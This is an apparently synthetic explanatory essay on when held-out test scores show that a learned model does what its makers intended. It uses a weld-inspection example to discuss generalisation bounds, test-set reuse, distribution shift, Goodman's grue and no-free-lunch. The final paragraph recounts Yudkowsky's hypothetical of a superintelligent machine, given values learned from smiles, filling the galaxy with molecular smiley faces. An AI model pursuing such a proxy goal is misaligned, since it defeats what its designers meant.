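# Learning a task from examples: when held-out performance reflects the intended behaviour

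## The task, the examples and the held-out score

Supervised learning makes a computer program from examples. People collect inputs, such as photographs or sentences, and attach to each one the output they want, called its label. A training procedure then searches for a program that reproduces those labels. To test the program, its makers run it on examples they kept out of training and count how often it is right, which gives the held-out score. Machine learning researchers treat this score as the standard evidence that a program does its job. It can be excellent evidence that the program will predict more labels of the same sort, but rather poor evidence that it does what its makers intended.

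### Why examples stand in for a rule

To write a program by hand, a programmer has to know the rule it should follow. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification as conveying to a system what its designers would like it to do, and notes that for many tasks the designers cannot express their intentions in precise mathematical language. For example, an experienced welder can see that a seam is bad, but if asked for the rule, he will offer rules of thumb about holes and uneven beads, to which a colleague can easily find exceptions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) concludes that people mostly cannot formalise the solution they intend for complex problems, so they need machine learning to estimate it from examples.

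An example specification is a task given only as inputs paired with desired or measured outputs, with no written rule. The intended behaviour is what the people who set the task want the system to do on every input it will receive, including those not in the examples.

People sometimes train a system on examples even when the rules are already known. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, criticizes firms for turning their standard operating procedures into data and then having a system relearn them, though it acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal. It also cites researchers who trained a program on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple rules. In those cases somebody can at least check the learned program against the rules, whereas with the welds they can check it only against more welds.

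### A factory, a gauge and 5,000 photographs

Suppose a factory wants a program that flags faulty welds from photographs. The engineers have 5,000 photographs. An ultrasonic gauge has read each weld as "faulty" or "sound", and that reading is the photograph's label, the output attached to the example. The factory needs to know whether a weld would give way in service, which the gauge measures imperfectly. Occasionally it misreads a weld for no reason visible in the photograph. This is random error, which a model can't learn as a pattern. The gauge also tends to read "faulty" wherever there is oil on the plate, and the oil shows in the photographs. This is systematic error, which a model can learn to reproduce because it recurs on a recognisable kind of input.

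The engineers set 1,000 photographs aside at random and train on the other 4,000, the training set. The model is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability of a fault. A loss function scores each output by its distance from the label, so an output near 0 for a weld labelled "faulty" gets a high loss. Course notes from Duke University define training as finding the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training set. Cotra's *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* describes training as a search over computer programs, since every setting of the parameters is a different candidate program.

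The usual search method is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters $\theta$, for which the output is worthless. On a small batch of photographs the computer works out, for each parameter, how the average loss $L$ would change if that one number went up slightly and the rest stayed put. The list of all these rates of change is the gradient, $\nabla L$. The computer then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss,

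$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the move, and repeats this with another batch, many thousands of times. Nothing in the procedure refers to cracks or to strength. It reduces disagreement with the gauge on 4,000 photographs.

Classifying every training example correctly is easy. The textbook section *Learning Issues* describes two agents, P and N. P treats the negative examples it has seen as the only negatives and calls everything else positive. N does the reverse, calling everything negative except the positive examples it has seen. Both classify every training example correctly, but they disagree about every other case. At the factory, P would flag every new weld and N would flag none. Any reason to prefer a third rule to both has to come from outside the data, from the learning procedure's inductive bias, which is its tendency to pick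 some of the rules that fit the examples over others.

This is why the engineers kept 1,000 photographs back. Write $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss on one example, and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $m$ held-out photographs and their labels. The engineers can compute the average on the left below, and they would like to know the quantity on the right, the average over all the examples that the same source could ever produce:

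$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(X), Y\big)\big].$$

The loss here can be simpler than the one used in training, such as 1 when the model disagrees with the gauge and 0 when it agrees. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the conditions for using the left-hand figure in place of the right-hand one. The held-out data must be independent of the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent draws from one distribution. The last condition means that no draw affects another and the distribution stays the same throughout. A random split of the 5,000 photographs largely meets this condition, but not if the engineers took three pictures of each weld and pictures of the same weld ended up on both sides of the split.

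A held-out set can be a validation set, used to choose between models or settings, or a test set, used only to report a result. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the field's practice to one trick, which is to allow anything on the training set and rank the models on the test set. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, are stricter and reserve the test set for the final model and perhaps a few reference models. By that standard, the factory's 1,000 photographs are a test set as long as the engineers have chosen their model without them. If the engineers compare a dozen models on the photographs and keep the best, the photographs have served as a validation set, and the engineers need photographs of other welds to report a result.

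### Four steps from a training score to intended behaviour

If the finished model agrees with the gauge on 99% of the training photographs, concluding that it flags bad welds takes four inferences. Any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

The first step is to generalise from the training examples to new examples of the same kind. At the factory, this step fails if the model has in effect memorised the 4,000 photographs and has little basis for judging a new one. A held-out score is meant to detect this failure, and statisticians can bound how far the score is likely to be from the model's true performance on examples of that kind.

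Step two goes from a score used to choose a model to an unbiased score. It fails if the engineers try twenty models on the same 1,000 photographs and report the best model's score, part of which is luck. If all twenty would agree with the gauge on 90% of welds in the long run, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best will score nearly 92% on average. Even people who know about this problem make the mistake. The University of Edinburgh notes describe a competitor on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, who kept adjusting his entry against the public leaderboard until he ranked second. When the organisers re-ranked the entries on a second, hidden test set, he dropped below one of the baselines they had supplied.

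The third step leads from the test inputs to the deployment distribution, which is the inputs the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. This step fails if the factory later changes its lamps or its steel, so that the new photographs no longer resemble the old ones. Any such difference is called distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

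It can be hard to tell from the outside which step has failed. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures on which computer vision researchers competed for years, and in 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for it by following the original recipe. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, though they kept their ranking. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets of pictures were made, which belongs to step three. If the cause had instead been researchers gradually fitting their models to the old test set through years of reuse, a failure of step two, one would expect the newer and more accurate models to show a larger drop, but theirs was smaller.

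Step four is the inference from agreement with the measurement to doing what was meant. It fails if the model learns to flag oil, because the gauge reads oily welds as faulty and every held-out label comes from the same gauge. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether an instrument captures the phenomenon it is claimed to measure. Even when the labels are perfectly accurate, the scoring rule can fail to reflect what was meant. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite WeatherBench, a standard test for forecasting programs, whose default metrics often penalise errors on storms and other rare, damaging events too lightly. Programs that score well on it often hedge at longer range with forecasts that are too smooth, which are of limited use to someone deciding whether to issue a storm warning.

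The order of the steps matters in practice because more photographs from the same line, labelled by the same gauge, help with steps one and two but cannot fix steps three and four, however many there are.

### Two meanings of "generalises well"

Researchers say that a model generalises well when it predicts further labels of the same kind. In the weld example, this means predicting the gauge reading for the weld in the next photograph from the same production line. In a second, more demanding sense, a model generalises well when it extends the examples as their author would. For the welds, this means giving the verdict the engineers would reach after a careful look, even on welds unlike any in the collection and on welds where the gauge is wrong.

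Geirhos and colleagues built a toy task that shows the difference between the two senses. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned to classify them by position. Most people would say the examples were about shape. The network had learned an unintended rule, meaning one that fits the examples but differs from the intended rule on other inputs.

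Engineers use much the same algorithms whether they want a model to predict the gauge or to judge welds as they would themselves. Progress on the first may largely bring progress on the second, since a model that cannot predict the gauge at all is unlikely to have learned much about welds. But a perfect predictor of the gauge would flag a sound weld on an oily plate, which the engineers would pass. Past a certain point, therefore, a model can only get better at predicting the gauge by getting worse at judging welds.

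The second sense has its own difficulty because it needs an author with a settled view. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", even if people often have clear expectations. The factory's engineers may well disagree about a faint surface mark on an alloy that none of them has worked with. If they do, a test has no right answer to score against until somebody decides what the factory wants.

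### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof about learning shows that a conclusion follows if certain assumptions hold. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that the measured scores $M(F)$ of a set of models, together with assumptions $A$, imply the inference $I$. Mathematicians can prove this implication and bound the error, but the proof doesn't establish that the assumptions hold at a particular factory, and nobody can directly test the assumption of independent draws. Other proofs show that no procedure could distinguish two rules using the available data.

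Records of past searches are mainly useful for studying step two. If engineers logged the validation score and a separate test score for every setting they tried, an analyst can count how often relying on the validation score led to a worse choice. These are real searches, and there may be thousands of them. But both scores usually depend on the same labelling, so comparing them will not reveal a consistent labelling error.

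In a controlled experiment, the researchers know the intended rule because they made the task, and they can change one thing at a time. This lets them establish causes, as with the stars and moons. The experiment tells them little about how often the same thing happens outside the laboratory, and the outcome they record may be a poor proxy for what they want to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a trial whose outcomes cover only the part of performance that an AI tool makes easier. The researchers cannot claim from the higher scores that anyone's ability has improved.

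Auditors recheck an existing test's labels by hand, which gives the most direct evidence on step four. One such check, by Shankar and colleagues in 2020, led to the estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet pictures have more than one plausible label. The factory could do the same by cutting open two hundred of its welds. This would show roughly how often the gauge is wrong and on what sort of weld, but not whether the model had learned the error.

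Only observing the model in actual use provides data from the deployment distribution. *Learning Issues* points out that the correct answers for new cases often become known eventually, so a deployed model's makers can keep evaluating it. But they become known for some kinds of cases more than others. Some of the welds that the model passes will crack in service, and the factory will hear about those. The welds it flags are scrapped, and unless somebody tests the scrap, nobody will learn how many would have held.

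## What statistics guarantee about a held-out score

Of the four steps, statisticians can quantify the first, to new examples of the same kind, and the second, to an unbiased score. They can say less about the third, where the inputs change, and nothing about the fourth.

### One model, fixed before the test

Suppose the engineers finished the weld model before anyone looked at the 1,000 held-out photographs. If the photographs are independent draws from one source, each has the same probability $R$ of producing a disagreement between the model and the gauge, like a biased coin that lands heads with probability $R$. This probability is the true error rate. The held-out error rate $\hat R$ is the share of disagreements among the $n$ held-out photographs ($n$ was written $m$ in the previous section).

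Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such a share strays far from the bias. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) gives it for any independent values between 0 and 1. Here it reads

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The engineers pick the risk $\delta$ they will accept of being wrong about the margin, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, and solve for $\varepsilon$:

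$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$ the logarithm is about 3.69, which gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 photographs and 1.4 points for 10,000. If the model agrees with the gauge on 90% of the 1,000, the engineers can be 95% confident that its long-run agreement lies between 85.7% and 94.3%. The 95% means that if many factories each drew a random test set and computed an interval this way, on average at most one in twenty intervals would miss the true rate. The margin shrinks only with the square root of $n$, so reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 photographs.

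The formula does not depend on the model or how it was produced, so long as the test photographs played no part in producing it. A network with a billion parameters gets the same margin as a rule of thumb. This is why a held-out score is so useful for neural networks, which are hard to analyse otherwise. The formula also gives a wider margin than necessary, because it has to hold for any error rate. For a model that errs about 10% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 1.9 points instead of 4.3.

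### The best of many models

Now suppose the engineers have $k$ finished models, all fixed in advance, and want to report the best. The margin must hold for whichever model wins, so they ask for one that holds for all $k$ at once. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that some model's score is out by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, and solving as before gives

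$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 photographs, the margin is 4.3 points for a single model and 7.3 points for 1,000 models. A million models would raise it only to 9.4. The margin grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so the list of models can be very long, but the engineers must write the whole list before they see any score.

### When each choice depends on earlier scores

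Few people work from a fixed list of models. They usually try one, look at its score and change something, so the next model depends on the test photographs through the scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that the relevant count must then include all the models people would have tried if the scores had been different, and that this number can grow exponentially.

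As a rough calculation, suppose each test returns a single bit, "better" or "worse". After $k$ tests there are $2^k$ possible sequences of results, each of which could have led the engineers to a different final model. Replacing $k$ with $2^k$ in the last formula changes $\ln k$ to about $0.7k$, so the margin grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. Exact scores carry more than one bit each, which makes this simple bound even looser.

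An analyst can reach that rate. Suppose 1,000 programs each label every photograph "faulty" or "sound" by the toss of a coin. Their rates of agreement with the gauge on the 1,000 test photographs differ from 50% by about 1.3 points on average. The engineers reverse the answers of every program that scored below half, then let all 1,000 vote. Each vote on a given test photograph is now right with probability of about 51.3%, and the majority is right about 79% of the time. On new photographs, the majority is still right only half the time. The reported score is therefore 29 points too high, which is four times the margin needed for 1,000 models chosen in advance.

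Each program contributes an edge of order $1/\sqrt n$, and pooling $k$ of them multiplies the edge by $\sqrt k$. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) likens the strategy to the common practice of selectively combining models, so an analyst might use a mild form of it without meaning to cheat. The strategy involves very little adaptivity, since only the final vote depends on the scores.

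This is a worst case, and real searches have mostly done much less damage. Part of the explanation may be that tested models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them is like testing far fewer. The same paper proves tighter bounds for such models. Another part is the number of possible labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that overfitting a test set takes more queries as the number of labels grows. They also attacked ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, which have 1,000 possible labels, using a good existing model's predictions. Their best attack raised the score by about 3% after 5,000 queries. They think a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to do as much by accident. That seems right to me for the full attack, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular search is safe.

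### A held-out set that survives reuse

The obvious remedy is to collect fresh photographs for every test, but then the number needed grows in proportion to the number of tests. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a cheaper one, which is to limit how much the analyst learns from each look. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst may do anything with the training set. Before work starts, somebody sets a threshold, for instance 0.04, and a budget. Each query then runs as follows:

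1. The analyst submits a quantity to average over examples, such as whether a given model agrees with the gauge.
2. The algorithm computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set, and compares the gap between them with the threshold plus a little random noise.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst already had that number, and learns only that the held-out set roughly confirms it.
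4. If the gap is larger, the model has overfitted the training set. The algorithm returns the held-out average with fresh noise added, and takes one unit from the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The proof uses differential privacy, which computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any answer. An analyst who sees only such answers can't learn the quirks of individual held-out photographs, and so can't fit a model to them. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of queries that use up budget stays below roughly the square of that size.

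Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label set by coin toss, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, and combined the best 500. This classifier scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within the 0.04 tolerance of the true accuracy. In a second run, where 20 attributes did carry some information, the analyst still found a good classifier.

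The experiment used less noise than the proof requires. With the theorem's constants, answering 1,000 queries with a five-point tolerance and a budget of one would take about seven million held-out examples, so the factory could not rely on the formal guarantee. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied the same idea to competition leaderboards of the kind that misled the Kaggle entrant. Their leaderboard changes a competitor's score only when a new entry beats his previous best by a clear margin.

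### Guarantees from the training score itself

Training is an extreme case of adaptive choice, because gradient descent uses the training labels at every step. Before deep learning, theorists could still draw conclusions from the training score alone, using a method called uniform convergence. The method is to find a single margin that holds for every model the procedure could return (the model class), and therefore for whichever model training produces.

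For a finite class, this is the formula for the best of $k$ models, where $k$ is the size of the class. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can take $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms. With 4,000 training photographs, the margin is about 53, although error rates only run from 0 to 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it rules out no possible error rate.

Better measures of a class ignore differences between models that have no effect on the data. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Another is Rademacher complexity,

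$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right],$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ by coin toss and $h(x_i)$ is a model's answer on input $i$. In words, toss a coin to label each training input, find the model in the class $\mathcal H$ that matches those labels best, and average over many rounds of tossing. A value near 0 means that the class can't follow noise, so a good training score is evidence of a real pattern. A value near 1 means that some model in the class would have fitted any labels at all.

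Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran nearly this test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. The results below are for networks trained without weight decay, which penalises large parameters, or data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the pictures.

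| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | true | 100.0% | 85.75% |
| Inception | random | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | true | 100.0% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron | true | 100.0% | 52.39% |
| Three-layer perceptron | random | 100.0% | 10.48% |

The networks fitted the training set even when the labels were random and there was nothing to learn. Their test accuracy was the same as guessing among ten categories. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

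Uniform convergence gives a margin that depends only on the class of models. That class is the same whether the labels are true or random, so the margin must be the same too. For Inception it must be at least 90 points, the gap on random labels, so it can't explain the 14-point gap on true ones. Zhang and colleagues made the same objection to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example changes the trained model, because it doesn't depend on the labels either. They also couldn't attribute the smaller gap to the usual restraints on a network. Inception still did well on true labels without weight decay or augmentation, and could still fit random labels with weight decay, although AlexNet with weight decay could not.

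They refuted an explanation of generalisation, not the held-out bound, which correctly identified every network that had memorised noise. Something about the procedure and the data together must favour models that generalise, but the size of the model class does not show what it is. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents the puzzle this way, as a learning algorithm that generalises well without a simple model class.

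### What newer theory adds

One way forward is to charge for the model that training found instead of for every model it might have found. In the PAC-Bayes approach, theorists spread a fixed budget of prior probability over all models before seeing the data, giving more to those with short descriptions. A model that takes $C$ bits to describe then has a margin of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

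This is the same formula as the one for many models, because there are about $2^C$ descriptions of that length. A model with a 100-bit description and 10,000 training examples has a margin of 6.4 points, regardless of the size of the class it came from.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied a bound of this type to language models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. To get a short description, they first trained a strong teacher model, then trained a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, sometimes only one, and rounded those numbers off. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of standard fine-tuning, and the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. Only the change from the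 original model counts towards the description. The proof therefore assumes that the original model was fixed independently of the training tasks, which is false if its developers had already trained it on them.

Other bounds are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a language model uses, about ten thousand, rather than its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the measured loss was 7.37 bits and the guaranteed upper limit was 14.84, while random guessing would give 15.62. With a calibration set of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the guaranteed limit was worse than random guessing.

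These results change little for the factory. Zhu and colleagues note that when nobody has used a labelled sample to choose the model, the description-length term disappears and only a Hoeffding-type term remains. Anyone who can get a fresh test set therefore gets a tighter margin with less work. The newer theory matters more as a partial answer to Zhang and colleagues, because it shows that some of what very large networks learn in fine-tuning can be described very briefly.

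### Failures too rare to show up

All these margins concern averages, and an average can look excellent while the system fails in a way that matters. Suppose the model passes 1,000 tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{1000} = 0.3\%.$$

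So a perfect score on 1,000 tests is compatible with about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The engineers would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, but it would be expected to occur about 100 times in a million uses.

Rare kinds of input raise a similar problem. If only 20 of the 1,000 photographs show a particular alloy, the margin for that alloy is 30 points, regardless of the margin for the whole set. The error rate also counts every failure equally, whether the weld supports a shelf or a bridge.

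### Inputs from a different source

So far the photographs in use have come from the same source as those in the test. If they don't, the engineers need some measure of how different the two sources are. Write $P$ for the distribution of photographs and labels behind the test and $Q$ for the one in use. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

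$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

"The model disagrees with the label" is one such event, and its probability is the error rate. It follows at once that

$$|R_P(f) - R_Q(f)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

so accuracy can change by up to the total variation distance and no more. Suppose 5% of the test welds were oily and 25% of the welds in use are, with everything else unchanged. The distance is 0.20. A model that is right on every clean weld and wrong on every oily one would fall from 95% to 75%, which is the full 20 points.

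However, the distance is often very large for harmless reasons. If the factory fits a new lamp that tints every picture slightly, a computer could tell old photographs from new ones perfectly, and the distance would be 1. The bound would then allow any drop in performance, though the tint might barely affect the model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes more refined bounds that add three terms: the error on the original source, a measure of the difference between the two sets of inputs, and the error of the best single model for both sources together. The last term can be large even when the inputs look identical, for example if a new gauge labels the same welds by another standard. Estimating it usually takes some labels from the new source. Once the engineers have enough of those, they can test the model on them and use Hoeffding's inequality again.

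### Learning without a fixed source

Online learning does not assume that examples come from a fixed source. In each round, the learner sees an input, predicts its label, and then finds out the correct one. The inputs may come in any order, even one chosen by an opponent to cause as many errors as possible.

A simple case shows how a guarantee is still possible. A learner starts with $N$ candidate rules, at least one of which is always right. In each round, it predicts what the majority of the remaining rules predict, then discards every rule that was wrong. Whenever it errs, at least half the remaining rules were wrong, so each error at least halves their number. The learner can therefore make at most $\log_2 N$ errors, which is 19 for a million rules, no matter how many rounds there are. If no rule is perfect, more elaborate methods keep the number of errors over $T$ rounds within about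 $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ of the best rule's.

These results limit how many errors the learner will make, but not when they will happen. Rules that agree on every steel weld may disagree on titanium. If the first titanium weld arrives in round 50,000, the learner may get it wrong after years without an error, and that weld might be in an aircraft. The method also needs the correct answer after every prediction, which at the factory would mean cutting open each weld.

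### The assumptions, and who can check them

The guarantees rest on different assumptions, some of which the engineers can check more easily than others:

- **Independent draws from one source.** The engineers can rule out obvious violations but cannot test this directly.
- **A model or list of models fixed before testing.** A log of every use of the held-out set can settle this. If the log shows repeated use, they need fresh data, a mechanism such as Thresholdout, or the much wider margin for adaptive choices.
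- **For bounds from the training score, a limited class or a short description.** Somebody has to fix the class or the method of description before seeing the training data.
- **The same source in use, or a known limit on the difference.** Comparing old and new photographs can reveal a change in the inputs, while a change in how labels relate to inputs shows up only in new labels.
- **For online learning, a good rule among the candidates and the correct answer after each round.** The second condition is easy to check, and the first becomes apparent only as the errors come in.

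Every guarantee concerns agreement with the labels. If the model disagrees with the gauge on 3% of welds and the gauge is wrong on 8%, the model is wrong on between 5% and 11%. The figure is 5% if every disagreement corrects a gauge error, and 11% if every disagreement is a new mistake.

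## What a finite set of examples leaves undecided

A guarantee about a held-out score limits how often a model errs, but it doesn't identify the rule the model has learned. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and in a small enough case we can count them.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose the engineers describe each weld by ten yes/no features, such as whether the plate has oil on it, the bead is uneven or the metal is titanium. That makes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible inputs. A rule labels each input "faulty" or "sound", so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules.

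Each correctly labelled example fixes one verdict and leaves the others free. After 200 distinct examples, 824 verdicts are still free, so $2^{824}$ rules fit. The engineers then test their model on 100 further inputs, and it gets them all right. However, $2^{724}$ rules, or about $10^{218}$, fit all 300 correct verdicts. On any other input, exactly half of those rules give "faulty" and half give "sound".

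This is consistent with the statistical guarantees, under which a model with a perfect held-out score probably makes few errors. Suppose the engineers drew the 300 inputs at random and settled on their model before the test. If the model were wrong on 23 or more of the 824 inputs outside the training set, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 100 test inputs right. They can therefore be 95% confident that it is wrong on at most 22 of the remaining 724. Most of the $2^{724}$ rules are wrong on hundreds of inputs, but a model of that kind, chosen in advance, would almost certainly have failed the test.

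So the score limits how many errors the model makes but doesn't show which inputs it gets wrong. About $5 \times 10^{41}$ rules differ from the model on 22 or fewer of the 724 inputs, and any of them could be the intended one. A few errors may still do a lot of harm if they fall on inputs that are common in use, or on the welds of a pressure vessel.

The limit also no longer applies if the examples are not a random sample of the inputs. If every example is a steel weld, the 512 titanium inputs never appear. Even if the engineers labelled all 512 steel inputs correctly, $2^{512}$ rules would still fit, one for each possible combination of verdicts on the titanium inputs.

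### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in 1954 with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and people first examine it before some chosen future date, or if it is blue and they don't examine it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims predict different colours for an emerald first examined after that date.

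"Grue" seems contrived because its definition mentions a date, but only to people who learned "green" and "blue" first. Its counterpart, "bleen", means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. To people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" would be the contrived word, because they would define it as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

The weld data can have the same symmetry. If the technicians record whether each weld is cracked, the rule "flag cracked welds" needs one feature, and the rule "flag cracked welds on steel and uncracked welds on titanium" needs two. If they instead record whether each weld is "cracked steel or uncracked titanium", the second rule needs one feature and the first needs two. The two recordings are identical on steel. A learner that prefers rules with fewer features will therefore treat titanium differently depending on which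 feature the technicians recorded.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, treat Goodman's riddle as a problem about describing induction rather than justifying it. Even if we knew that past patterns would continue, we would still have to choose which of the many patterns to extend. Goodman asked what makes some predicates "projectable" and looked for the answer in how people had used those words before, which is information about the people describing the emeralds that can't be found in the emeralds themselves.

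### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gave the difficulty a general mathematical form, now known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl and $2^8 = 256$ possible rules for which kinds are tasty.

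Suppose a learning algorithm sees the correct labels for six kinds. Four rules fit, one for each way of labelling the other two. Whatever the algorithm predicts for those two, it is right about both under one of the four rules, right about one of them under two rules, and wrong about both under the last. Its average error is therefore 1/2. The same holds whatever the first six labels were, so the average over all 256 rules is also 1/2. In general, write $\mathcal F$ for the set of all rules and $S_f$ for the training inputs with the labels that rule $f$ gives them. For every learning algorithm $A$,

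$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{f \in \mathcal F} \mathrm{err}_{\text{unseen}}\big(A(S_f),\, f\big) = \frac12 .$$

The average gives equal weight to every possible relation between inputs and labels, not just those in problems people actually meet. The error covers only inputs outside the training set and counts every mistake equally, because the result can fail under other loss functions. In Wolpert's full version, the same input can have different labels at different times, and inputs can occur with any frequencies.

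The theorem also applies to held-out testing. Cross-validation chooses between algorithms by repeatedly training them on part of the data and scoring them on the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines a scientist who picks the algorithm with the best cross-validation score and a colleague who picks the one with the worst. Both procedures turn data into predictions, so both are learning algorithms, and they do equally well when averaged over all rules. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct a case where the colleague wins. In his view, contests with hidden test sets rest on an assumption about which problems occur in the world that scientists never dispute but find very hard to write down.

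The main objection is to the equal weights. If all rules are equally likely, an unseen input is equally likely to have either label, however many labels the learner has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who called this the definition of a universe in which learning is impossible. In the ten-feature example, somebody who believed this assumption would have to attribute a model's perfect score on 100 held-out inputs to a one-in-$10^{30}$ coincidence, and would still give the model only a 50% chance of being right on the next input.

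Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a tool and doesn't recommend it as a belief. He adds that pointing out that the real world is not uniform isn't enough, because its departure from uniformity might favour a different algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on him, since he has given no reason to put any probability distribution on learning problems, let alone a uniform one. They still accept that any algorithm that takes only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, which is a weaker claim that doesn't depend on an average.

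That weaker claim is enough to show that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, but it doesn't make all algorithms equally unjustified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take both the data and a class of candidate rules as input. Given enough data, choosing the candidate with the fewest training errors will do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, while choosing the one with the most errors will do nearly as badly as the worst.

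This is consistent with no free lunch because even the best rule in the class may be poor. If the labels of all 1,024 inputs were coin tosses, the best of 1,000 rules written down in advance would agree with about 55% of them, and the method would find a rule nearly that good. The engineers therefore need a reason to believe that their class contains a good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say this is harder to assess for deep neural networks, where the method is difficult to separate from the class.

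### Magical categories

The argument so far applies to any rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, applied it to human values in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*. He was answering Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal that machines learn to recognise happiness from human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, and so would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

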